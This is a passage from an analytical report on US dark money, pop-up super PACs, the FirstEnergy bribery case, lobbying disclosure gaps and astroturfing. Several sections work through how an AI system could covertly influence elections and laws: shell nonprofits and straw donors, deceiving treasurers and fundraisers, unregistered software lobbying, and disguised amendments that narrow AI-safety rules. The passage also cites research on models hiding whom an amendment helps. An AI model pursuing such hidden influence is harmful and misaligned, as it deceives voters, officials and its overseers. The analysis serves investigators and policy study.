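To avoid counting money twice, Massoglia added each group's television and online spending, compared the sum with what the group had told the FEC, and kept only the larger number. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out unreported radio ads, streaming services, some local television and paid influencers. Each platform also sets its own definition of a political ad. On the other hand, the total may include some spending that wasn't meant to influence elections, since some ads naming a senator in the spring may really be about a bill. That would affect the television and online figures, but not the $1.3 billion, because super PACs exist to influence elections.

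Between 2012 and 2022, dark money nonprofits moved from buying ads themselves to funding super PACs, so the direct spending they report understates dark money in elections. That spending peaked at about $309 million in 2012 and was below $25 million in 2022. Dark money is also concentrated among a few groups. One nonprofit, Future Forward USA Action, which backed Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris, accounted for about a sixth of the 2024 total.

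### Groups formed just before a vote

A super PAC must report large ad purchases within 24 or 48 hours, but it reports its donors only at set intervals. In 2026 the last donor reports before the November election covered money received up to 14 October. Super PACs had until 3 December, a month after the vote, to name anyone who gave after that.

Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* counted 65 super PACs in the 2026 cycle that spent money before an election and revealed their backers only afterwards. Together they spent about $80 million. Politico, quoted in Goddard's *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (2026), found that by mid-June super PACs had spent more than $48 million on congressional primaries without having to name their donors before the vote, ten times as much as in 2018.

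One group, Our Heritage Matters, registered on 15 October, the first day a group could register without having to report its donors before the election. It had spent more than $8 million in 61 races by 2 November, according to *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* (Cook, 2026). Over $4.4 million supported third-party candidates and over $3.5 million opposed Republicans. Voters could have worked out from the spending reports that somebody wanted Republicans to lose votes, but they could not have identified the donors.

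Even when super PACs disclose their donors late, the public learns who funded them, unless the donor is a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Just after the midterms, the New York Times reported that a cluster of Democratic super PACs had received at least $26 million from a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier, as quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and a watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about it. According to a Times story excerpted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026), the December reports revealed many of the late moves but not everyone who had paid for them.

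The Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district shows how much an outsider can find out about such a group. On 13 March 2026 a lawyer in Dayton, Ohio, incorporated a nonprofit called Tamarack Aspen Inc. in Delaware. Three days later a super PAC called Kentucky 4th PAC registered with the FEC. Between 1 and 28 April the nonprofit gave the super PAC $3,500,750 in five payments, and the super PAC spent the money on ads supporting the incumbent, Thomas Massie.

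The super PAC Kentucky 4th PAC owed the FEC a donor report on 7 May, twelve days before the primary, but did not file it until 3 June, two weeks after the vote and two days after the Campaign Legal Center complained. The case is usually described as an example of clever timing, including in Petry's account for the Brennan Center, but the dates in the Campaign Legal Center's complaint suggest a simpler explanation, that the super PAC missed its deadline.

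The report named Tamarack Aspen as the only donor. The Campaign Legal Center's researchers then searched the web, business directories, securities filings and social media for the nonprofit. They found no activity apart from its gifts, and its Dallas address was a FedEx shipping centre. They allege it is a straw donor. By July its gifts made up nearly all of the $6.7 million the super PAC had raised, and nobody outside knew whose money it was, according to WKMS's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race* (2026).

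The complaint remains an allegation, and the FEC has lacked the quorum needed to act on it. Public records let researchers identify the dates, the amounts, the lawyer and the treasurer within days of seeing the late report. To go further, they would have needed the power to demand bank records or question the lawyer's client.

Sometimes a donor's name is never published. A nonprofit called Conservatives Network appeared during Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary, spent over $600,000 on one ad supporting Eric Schmitt, who is now a senator, and then went dormant. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026) says the source of the money is still unclear.

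### FirstEnergy and the law it paid for

Investigators in Ohio found the donor, but only after the hidden money had bought a law. FirstEnergy, an Akron electricity company, wanted the state to rescue two struggling nuclear plants, Perry and Davis-Besse. Larry Householder, a Republican state legislator who wanted to be speaker of the Ohio House, controlled a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Generation Now. FirstEnergy and its subsidiaries gave the nonprofit $59 million between 2017 and March 2020, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

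FirstEnergy also had its own nonprofit, Partners for Progress. It was formed in February 2017, shortly after FirstEnergy executives flew with Householder on the company jet to Donald Trump's inauguration. E&E News' *FirstEnergy says it paid millions for political favors* reports that executives controlled the group, put $25 million of company money into it and directed $15 million of that to Generation Now.

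Prosecutors said Householder's side used the money to elect his chosen candidates in 2018 and make him speaker in January 2019. That summer the legislature passed House Bill 6, which contained a $1.3 billion bailout for the plants. Opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum to repeal the law. Householder's allies then spent $38 million on what the authorities called a dirty-tricks campaign to keep it off the ballot, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*, and the referendum failed to qualify.

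The nonprofits hid FirstEnergy's role from voters, but Householder always knew who was paying. FirstEnergy later admitted that it had used such groups because they let executives conceal "the nature, source and control of payments" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*).

People and bank records, rather than a public filing, exposed the scheme. A consultant on the repeal campaign went to the FBI after Matt Borges, a lobbyist on Householder's side, offered him money for inside information. The consultant recorded their later conversations, and undercover agents taped another lobbyist. The FBI also followed the payments through the nonprofits' accounts. It arrested Householder and four others in July 2020, a year after the law passed.

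Generation Now and two of the men pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Householder and Borges in 2023, and Householder received 20 years in prison and Borges five. FirstEnergy agreed in 2021 to pay $230 million and to publish its gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies the same year. A jury deadlocked in March 2026 in the state trial of two former FirstEnergy executives, and a grand jury has indicted them again (Brown, 2026, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*).

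A company may legally give to a 501(c)(4); the crime here was trading money for official acts. If FirstEnergy had only funded candidates who already supported nuclear subsidies, without any bargain, it might have got the law it wanted legally. An AI system that took this slower approach would not need a corrupt politician or a go-between who might secretly record conversations for investigators.

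### What the AI industry's super PACs reveal

Two networks with money from the AI industry spent heavily in the 2026 elections, and they organised their funding differently. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, is itself a super PAC, so its donors are public. They include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Together these donors gave $125 million, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The filings show gifts from OpenAI's president and investors, though press accounts often call this OpenAI's money.

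Leading the Future passed $20 million each to Think Big, which runs ads aimed at Democratic voters, and American Mission, which runs ads aimed at Republicans. Anyone can see those transfers in FEC records.

The opposing network wants stronger safeguards, and its main funder is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). It has given $24.3 million to three super PACs, whose reports list it as the donor, but it does not have to disclose its own donors. The public knows that Anthropic gave it $40 million because Anthropic announced the gifts.

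*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the money on the condition that it not go to elections. Nobody outside the nonprofit can check whether it followed that condition. Other donors may have supplied the whole $24.3 million, but their names and the amounts they gave are not public. Even if the nonprofit keeps to the condition, a large gift for other work can free unrestricted money for campaigns.

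The filings for both networks reveal very little about motive. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The same source paid for both ads. A voter who saw either one would have had to look up the sponsor, and then the sponsor's funder, to learn that the AI industry was involved.

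Super PACs can also obscure whom they ultimately pay. Think Big reported that 96.8% of its spending went to one of the Delaware companies in the complaint described earlier, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. If the allegation is right, the public can see who gave the money and which candidates it helped, but not who made the ads or chose the audiences. Those suppliers would be useful witnesses for anyone investigating whether a person or an AI system was making the decisions.

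### Does the money change results?

The AI industry gained little from its election spending in 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and that their largest bet on a competitive general election, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, failed. In the New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network clearly got what it wanted.

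*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines results for the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money went to the Ohio Senate race, where cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown.

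This is weaker evidence against the power of money than it looks. Democrats did well across the country, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes widespread anger about data centres, so the Republicans the industry backed might have lost by more without the ads. Win rates can also overstate the power of money. White points out that these super PACs also give small sums to near-certain winners, which improves their record without changing any result.

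Steven Levitt (1994) compared US House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that differences in their appeal mostly cancelled out, and found that extra spending had very little effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and similar methods. Its best estimate of the average effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. It did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

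Television advertising seems to work somewhat better. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that candidates gain votes when they air more ads than their opponents, and that they gain more in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

On this evidence, secret money is most likely to matter in primaries and little-noticed state races, where campaigns spend less and fewer reporters are watching. The AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. But the side that spends more can still lose a primary. Petry reports that John Cornyn and his allies greatly outspent Ken Paxton in the 2026 Republican Senate runoff in Texas, which Paxton won.

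Money can also influence politicians without swaying any voters, because they may fear a rich opponent or feel grateful to a rich friend. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress depended on this fear. A donor who stays completely hidden gives up that advantage. To make a senator fear it, an AI system would have to let the senator know that somebody was behind the money and what they wanted. It could do this through a human representative, as FirstEnergy did, but that person would be a witness.

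### Who would have to sign, and who would have to be fooled

An AI system that only advises a company would not need to deceive anyone. It could recommend a gift to an established 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an executive could approve the gift, and the nonprofit could later support a super PAC. The company's name would not appear in the FEC's records, and no public record would show how the company decided to give. The evidence would be in the company's payment records and the nonprofit's donor files, which investigators can subpoena.

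If the AI system controlled the company's money, at least one person at the nonprofit would still have to accept the same gift. Fundraisers usually want to meet a large donor, partly to ask for more. A human representative could attend that meeting, or the system might persuade the fundraiser by email that the company was an ordinary business whose owner preferred not to meet. This would be much harder if the nonprofit asked who owned the company and who had approved the gift, though no federal disclosure rule requires it to ask who approved the gift.

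Running the whole chain would involve more people. Somebody has to incorporate the nonprofit, an officer has to sign its annual return, and each bank account has to be tied to a person. Cook writes that forming a super PAC takes only a name, an email address and a mailing address, but the registration form also requires a treasurer and a bank. Kentucky 4th PAC's *FEC Form 1* (2026) names Gary Backus as treasurer. By law, a committee may not raise or spend anything without a treasurer.

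The treasurer signs the donor reports, and the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* warns that the signer may face penalties for false or incomplete information. This gives the treasurer a reason to ask about the immediate donor, but no one further back. If a nonprofit sent the money, a report that names it looks complete. To keep the treasurer's cooperation, an AI system would mainly have to make the nonprofit look like a real organisation that had decided to give.

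The nonprofit's officers would be harder to mislead, because they should know who funds it and who decides how it spends. If the nonprofit existed only to pass on money from an AI-controlled company, it would be a straw donor, and officers who knew this could face prosecution. But an officer might be careless, or might accept a fee for the use of their name and ask no questions. Political professionals already run several such groups at once, so they might not find it strange if a new client communicated only in writing.

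Ad sellers keep records too. Television stations must publish the names of a political sponsor's officers or directors, and Google and Meta ask political advertisers to verify their identity. An investigator using these records would find the same few people as on the FEC forms.

The amount of money needed is another obstacle for an AI system with no wealthy owner. Tamarack Aspen's first payment, $950,500, was more than nine times the budget that Andon Labs gave its shop-running agent Luna. Influencing a state legislative primary might cost far less and would attract less attention.

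An investigator who suspected such a nonprofit would also have to wait for its annual return. A 501(c)(4) formed in March 2026 that uses the calendar year does not have to file its first return until May 2027, and it can extend the deadline to November 2027, a year after the election it spent money to influence.

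## Lobbying without revealing the real client

Companies and other groups report spending more than $4 billion a year on lobbying the US federal government to influence what officials do in office. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) lets the public see who pays for much of this work, but it applies only when a paid individual does enough of it. The public record names whoever hired the lobbyist as the client, and that may be a company or coalition acting for someone else.

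### When lobbying has to be registered

*Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021) sets out the definitions that determine what the LDA covers. A client is any person or entity that pays someone else to lobby on its behalf, and a company whose own staff lobby for it counts as its own client. A lobbying contact is an oral or written communication, including email, made to a covered official on a client's behalf about legislation, regulations, federal programmes and contracts, or nominations that need Senate approval.

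Covered officials include every member of Congress and the staff of members, committees and party leaders. In the executive branch, covered officials are mainly the president, vice president, White House staff, political appointees, and generals and admirals. An email to a career civil servant who is drafting a regulation is usually not a lobbying contact.

A lobbyist is an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. Lobbying must also take up at least 20% of the time the individual spends working for that client over a three-month period. Research and planning that support a contact count towards the 20%.

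Even then, a lobbying firm has to register only if it earns more than $3,500 a quarter from a client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists only if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. These thresholds apply until January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. They are low enough that the tests for contacts and time usually decide who registers, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

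The U.S. House guidance gives an example of how the tests combine. Two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

The Act also exempts many communications, including testimony to a committee, requests for a meeting, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Those who do register don't have to name the officials they spoke to or say which side of an issue the client was on.

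### Advisers, coalitions and appeals to the public

A well-connected adviser can earn a great deal without becoming a lobbyist. In 2017 AT&T paid $600,000 and the drug company Novartis paid $1.2 million to Essential Consultants, a shell company belonging to Donald Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen. Cohen had not registered as a lobbyist, and the companies said they wanted insight into the new administration. The public found out in May 2018, when a lawyer in a separate dispute with Trump published details of the payments.

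Nobody knows how much work of this kind goes on. The political scientist Timothy LaPira estimated in 2013 that Washington had about one unregistered lobbyist for every registered one, and that total spending in 2012 was around $6.7 billion, roughly twice the reported amount. His estimates are rough and include a lot of work that the law does not treat as lobbying.

Coalitions and trade associations create a different gap because the law treats the group as the client. The filing names a member as an affiliated organisation only if that member pays more than $5,000 a quarter and actively participates. In one example from the U.S. House guidance, an association collects $12 million a year from 1,000 members who each pay $1,000 a month. A member that sits on the group overseeing the association's lobbying goes unlisted because it pays only $3,000 a quarter. In another example, a member pays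 $30,000 a month, attends the annual meeting and informally passes on its list of legislative priorities, but goes unlisted because none of this counts as active participation.

A filing can also leave out an affiliate if the client's public website lists it as a member or contributor, unless the affiliate largely controls the lobbying. A filing that leaves out an affiliate this way must give the web address, so a researcher has to follow the link to find the name and may need an archived copy if the page has changed.

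In 2009, the health insurers' trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans, publicly supported health reform in principle while giving $86.2 million to the US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigned against the Democrats' bill. Bloomberg identified the insurers as the source of the money in November 2010, about eight months after the bill became law, from tax records and people who knew about the payment.

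Much of that money paid for advertising and other appeals to the public, which the LDA does not treat as lobbying. The House guidance gives the example of a company that wants a bypass built around a city and pays for ads urging residents to contact their representatives. If the company is registered, it must report the cost of producing its lobbying plan but not the cost of placing the ads. A company that only ran the ads would not need to register.

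### Working for foreign clients

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) sets no minimum for how much an agent is paid or what share of their time the work takes. It applies to anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work in the United States, such as lobbying officials, doing public relations or handing out money. Foreign principals include foreign governments and political parties, foreign companies, and most people outside the country. Trying to sway the American public about US policy counts as political activity, so FARA can cover an advertising campaign that the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) does not.

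FARA has wide exemptions, though. Diplomats don't have to register, nor do people engaged in purely commercial, religious, academic or artistic work, or lawyers representing a foreign client in court. Someone who lobbies for a foreign company can usually register under the LDA instead. Investigators learn less from an LDA registration, because FARA requires agents to file their contracts and describe their contacts with officials, while the LDA requires neither. Under Justice Department regulations, the LDA exemption doesn't apply when a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

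Paul Manafort, who later chaired Trump's 2016 campaign, exploited that exemption. In 2012, while working for Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, he recruited two Washington firms, Mercury and the Podesta Group, to lobby Congress. Their official client was a nonprofit in Brussels, the European Centre for a Modern Ukraine. The Centre signed a statement that no government or party controlled it, and the firms registered under the LDA. Prosecutors said that Manafort and his deputy directed the work for Yanukovych and paid the firms more than $2 million from offshore accounts.

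Both firms registered under FARA in 2017, after the lobbying had become a public controversy. A client's signed assurance had been enough to keep the wrong name in the public record for five years. Court documents showed that some of the firms' own staff had doubted the arrangement during the work, and one had called the Centre a "fig leaf". Manafort pleaded guilty in 2018 to a conspiracy that included breaking FARA. Prosecutors closed their investigation of the firms without charges.

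### When software writes to Congress

If an AI system emails a Senate aide twenty times on a company's behalf to ask for changes to a bill, each email is probably a lobbying contact. The definition covers any written communication made for a client and does not require a human author. But contacts trigger registration only if a lobbyist makes them, and a lobbyist must be an individual. The company pays for the software but does not employ it, and it is unclear how a test based on working time would apply to a program that can write a letter in seconds.

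Read literally, the law would allow a company to lobby Congress constantly through software without registering, as long as none of its staff met the definition of a lobbyist. A prosecutor could argue that the employee who runs the software is making the contacts, just as she would be if she dictated letters to an assistant. That argument is reasonable, but she would meet the definition only if she also spent at least 20% of her time for the company on lobbying.

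AI makes it less likely that an employee who lobbies will count as a lobbyist. Someone who once spent a quarter of her time following bills and writing to Congress might now spend an hour a week approving what an AI system has prepared. If she has other duties, she no longer counts as a lobbyist, although her company contacts Congress as often as before. This could happen even at a company that isn't trying to hide anything.

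Someone whose only job was to approve the messages would still be a lobbyist, even at an hour a week, because all her work for the client would be lobbying. The company might still not have to register, since her pay and the software could easily cost less than $16,000 a quarter. If the company already had other registered lobbyists, it would probably have to count the software in the lobbying spending it reports, but the report would give only a total rounded to the nearest $10,000.

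US law defines a lobbying firm as one that employs at least one lobbyist for an outside client. A company selling automated lobbying would not qualify if its staff never contacted officials, even if its software sent letters to Congress for a hundred customers. Those customers would have to work out their own legal obligations.

Officials have only a limited right to know who is behind a lobbying message. A person who lobbies a covered official by phone or face to face must, if asked, say whether they are registered and name the client. U.S. House guidance requires such disclosures in written messages only when a foreign entity is involved. An aide who receives an email sent on behalf of a purely American client can ask who the client is, but this rule does not require the sender to answer.

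Nobody appears to have tested any of this in court. The Act's opening findings concern "the efforts of paid lobbyists", so a judge who considered its purpose would find little support for extending it to software.

### When an AI-run company hires a firm

A company controlled by an AI system could hire a human lobbying firm, and the firm could register without difficulty. The company would count as the client because it is an entity paying for the lobbying. On the registration form, the firm would give the company's name, address, principal place of business and a general description of what it does. The firm would not have to disclose who chose it or who decides what to lobby for.

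The rule on affiliated organisations applies only to an "organization", which the statute defines as a person or entity "other than an individual". The filing must therefore name a company that funds and directs another company's lobbying, but it need not name a wealthy American who does the same through a company she owns. It also would not name an AI system that directed the whole campaign.

Disclosure rules are stricter for foreign control. A registration must identify any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client or that controls or finances its activities to a substantial degree, and U.S. House guidance treats 20% control as substantial. "Foreign entity" means the same as "foreign principal" in FARA, so it can include an individual abroad. If a foreign owner let an AI system run her American company, the registration would still have to name her because of her shares. A memberless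 LLC of the kind Bayern describes would have no owner to list.

The guidance calls for firms to use "due diligence" when they file, but it doesn't explain what that involves. It doesn't require them to verify who is behind a company, as banks must, and the Act has no special record-keeping rules. Civil fines of up to $200,000 apply only to knowing violations, and criminal penalties only to those who act "knowingly and corruptly". A firm that honestly believed it was working for a small software business would face little legal risk if an AI system turned out to control that business, and its filing might be entirely accurate.

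The guidance describes the Lobbying Disclosure Act's policy as to "promote disclosure of real parties in interest", and it lets a parent company register in place of its subsidiaries when the parent actually controls the lobbyist's work. This gives regulators some basis for looking past the name on a contract. But they would need to find a person or organisation to name instead, and the guidance does not have the force of law.

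Lobbyists have their own reasons to ask more about a client than the law requires. They need to be paid, to avoid representing two clients with opposing interests, and to have an answer when a senator asks who the client is. A firm might accept a client that communicated only in writing, but it would probably want to know why a company with no familiar executives cared about an obscure clause in a tax bill. The firm's notes and emails would be useful evidence for an investigator.

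FARA similarly treats a company formed abroad as a foreign principal whether people or software run it, so an American consultant who took its instructions would have to register or find an exemption. If a foreign government used an AI system to instruct the consultant, the government would be the principal and the software would only be its means of communication. The consultant might not know who the principal was. If she thought she was doing market research for a private client, she would be hard to prosecute, because FARA defines political activity partly by what the person doing it believes or intends, and criminal liability requires a wilful violation.

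An AI system could also lobby through a trade association, without hiring anyone. A company that takes the system's advice could pass the system's priorities to an association it already belongs to, and the association's lobbyists would take them to Congress. The association's filing would not name the company as long as the company did not help plan or direct the lobbying. Investigators would find the link only in the association's correspondence, or perhaps in the company's own lobbying report. If the company is registered to lobby, that report must include the share of its dues that pays for lobbying.

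### How well AI can do the work

The best-known early test of AI lobbying came from John Nay, who now runs the company leading work on Delaware's proposed AI-run companies. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a public company's description of its business. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain its answer and rate its confidence. If it answered yes, it then wrote a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

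GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 pairs of bills and companies. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9%, only about 20 fewer correct answers. The previous version of GPT-3 scored 52.2%, and Nay took this improvement as a sign that AI could keep getting better at lobbying tasks quickly.

The letters were less impressive. The model's first letter for the drug company Alkermes warmly endorsed a bill that would have made drug companies negotiate their prices with Medicare. Nay then added instructions to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them. The second letter praised the bill's aims and asked the government to consider research and marketing costs when negotiating prices. The model could disguise a commercial motive when told to, but it had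 not identified the company's interests without those instructions.

That model is now several generations old. Current ones can read a full bill, the laws it amends and a company's accounts. A Politico investigation, summarised in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. The investigation drew on eight people with experience of the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. One person who had advised the office said it spent longer fixing the AI drafts than it would have spent writing the bills itself.

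Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* reports that requests to the office were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, and that one congressional staffer thought people and organisations outside Congress were a big part of the problem. The increase does not show how much AI contributed, since the office was already busy before AI tools became common. In the 2023–24 Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced.

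Errors in AI drafts are good evidence that the people using these tools aren't checking them carefully, but weaker evidence about what a capable model could produce given the relevant statutes and time to revise. Even a draft with mistakes can get a group's idea in front of a member of Congress.

City councillors in Brazil have already passed a law without knowing that a colleague had used AI to write it. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. His colleagues noticed nothing unusual about the text and the council passed it unanimously. He revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it had taken effect. The measure was popular and harmless, and a human politician had chosen its goal.

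Nay worries about a gradual loss of human supervision as well as AI systems with hidden goals. Companies save money each time they let software assess a bill or write a letter with less human review, and policy could drift towards outcomes that nobody chose. In a shorter account of the test, Nay asks where the law should draw the line between human and AI influence, and how lobbying disclosure should change as a result. He also thinks cheaper lobbying could help charities and ordinary citizens compete with large companies.

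### Changes too small to notice

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier say they think AI will be most useful for finding small changes to the law. They discuss "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for short provisions that serve a narrow interest. The beneficiary can be hard to identify from the text. They cite a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to privacy advocates, but it was backed by Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

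Sanders and Schneier describe a system with three parts. The first generates possible amendments and predicts whether a reader would notice their effect. The second estimates how much each amendment would be worth to a company. The third uses records of past votes, contributions and relationships to work out which legislators to approach and what might persuade them. A team of lobbyists might need weeks to compare a few options, whereas software could compare a huge number of them in every state legislature at once.

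McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act in the Senate Finance Committee, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments had gone straight into amendments, and that amendments were more likely to pass when the groups behind them had given money to senators on the committee. Sanders and Schneier infer that software could learn to predict which amendments will succeed. That is plausible, but the pattern does not prove that the money changed any votes, because groups may give to senators who already agree with them.

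Finding one or two amendments that look routine but are very valuable to the client is more useful than generating millions. A legislator has to introduce each amendment, and few would sponsor a change they couldn't explain. In a bill on AI safety, for instance, a slightly narrower definition of the systems it covers could exempt a whole class of them. An AI system that wanted to avoid regulation would benefit more from such a change than from a bill with its own title and press coverage.

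*Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could reword an amendment so that other models were less likely to identify the company it was meant to help.

Legislators and their opponents can use AI to read bills too. Vermont state representative Monique Priestley regularly uses language models to summarise legislation, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. A rival company could have software check every amendment for provisions that might hurt it, and Google would have had good reason to do so in Massachusetts. This defence is weakest when a provision harms everyone a little but no organised group much, because nobody then has a strong reason to look for it. Summaries can also make a harmful provision harder to notice if they leave it out.

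Expert human readers are also under strain. Stan reports that the average experience of the House office's attorneys has fallen by 22% since the 2019–20 Congress, and that 58% of them have served less than ten years. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) describes the office as swamped with AI-generated bills full of errors. Less experienced lawyers with more mistakes to correct could more easily miss a disguised provision. However, there is no publicly documented case of an AI system designing such a provision and getting it into law.

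Sanders and Schneier say the main limit on their system is that human lobbyists would still have to meet legislators and somebody would have to supply the money. They conclude that AI will mostly help those who already have wealth and connections.

### Would officials listen to a hidden client?

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether being a known donor helps people get meetings with congressional offices in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, emailed 191 congressional offices to ask them to meet with some of its members about a bill. These members all lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly varied whether the email called them "local campaign donors" or "local constituents", and left the rest of the request almost unchanged.

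Offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available 12.5% of the time when they expected to meet donors, and 2.4% of the time when they expected to meet ordinary constituents. The figures were 18.8% and 5.5% when other senior staff, such as legislative directors, were also counted.

Because the wording was randomly assigned, the experiment is strong evidence that the word "donors" caused the difference. The size of the difference is less certain, since only about a dozen of the 191 requests led to a meeting with a member or chief of staff. The experiment also measured access, not votes, and a meeting may change nothing. Most of the people the offices believed were donors still did not see anyone senior.

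The result suggests that an AI system would buy less access with money hidden from everyone than with money the official knows about, because a legislator cannot reward a donor she has never heard of. The donor's name can stay out of public filings, as FirstEnergy's did in Ohio, but someone has to tell the official whose money it was. If a visitor claimed to be a donor, the office could also check the FEC's records, where a secret gift would not appear under the visitor's name.

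Clients also seem to pay for personal connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so much of what they had been selling was probably access to that senator. An AI system could learn everything such a lobbyist knew about tax law and still lack those connections.

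Another theory of lobbying is more favourable to AI. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and arguments that overworked offices cannot produce themselves. An AI system could supply all of these cheaply without donating money. But legislators' staff can now get similar help from their own AI tools, which makes an outsider's draft less valuable. Staff would also have to trust a stranger's draft enough to use it, and a careful office would want to know who sent it and why.

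An AI system seeking a senior official's attention would do best to use a human representative the official already knew. If that person did enough work to count as a lobbyist, quarterly lobbying reports would list their name, the company that hired them and the issues they worked on. An investigator could then ask the lobbyist who gave the instructions and whether they had ever met that person.

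## Manufactured public support: comments, letters and paid online voices

Officials may read a letter from a constituent they don't know, even if they would never meet an unknown lobbyist. A client with no connections can therefore reach officials through letters, public comments and online posts, as long as the officials believe that ordinary people wrote them. Making organised or paid advocacy look like spontaneous public opinion is called astroturfing, and companies were paying for it long before software could write a convincing letter.

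### How officials judge public opinion

Few legislators can afford regular polls of their own districts, so they judge opinion from emails, phone calls, public meetings, local news and social media. These signals can mislead them even when they are all genuine. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that state legislative candidates in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. One explanation they suggested was that Republican voters had been contacting politicians more often.

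People have faked most of these signals. In 2009 a Washington firm working for a coal industry group sent members of Congress letters against a climate bill, forged on the letterheads of local charities and civil rights groups. In New Orleans, a subcontractor for the electricity company Entergy paid actors to support a new power plant at city council hearings. The actors got about $60 for attending and $200 for speaking. Some of them talked to a local news site, and the council fined Entergy $5 million.

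Federal agencies must invite public comments on most new regulations and respond to the significant points people raise. One comment that identifies a legal flaw can matter more than a million that only say yes or no, because the process is not a vote. Local boards often include elected politicians, who may pay more attention to how many people take each side.

### The 22 million comments on net neutrality

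In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, proposed repealing the net neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each.

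The same campaign sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reports that on the other side, one college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million fake comments, using software that made up names and addresses.

The industry campaign mostly used the names of real people. Its lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketers. They were supposed to offer gift cards and prize draws to people who agreed to sign a comment, but several used people's names without asking them. The Independent reports that two lead generators, LCX Digital Media and Lead ID, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers.

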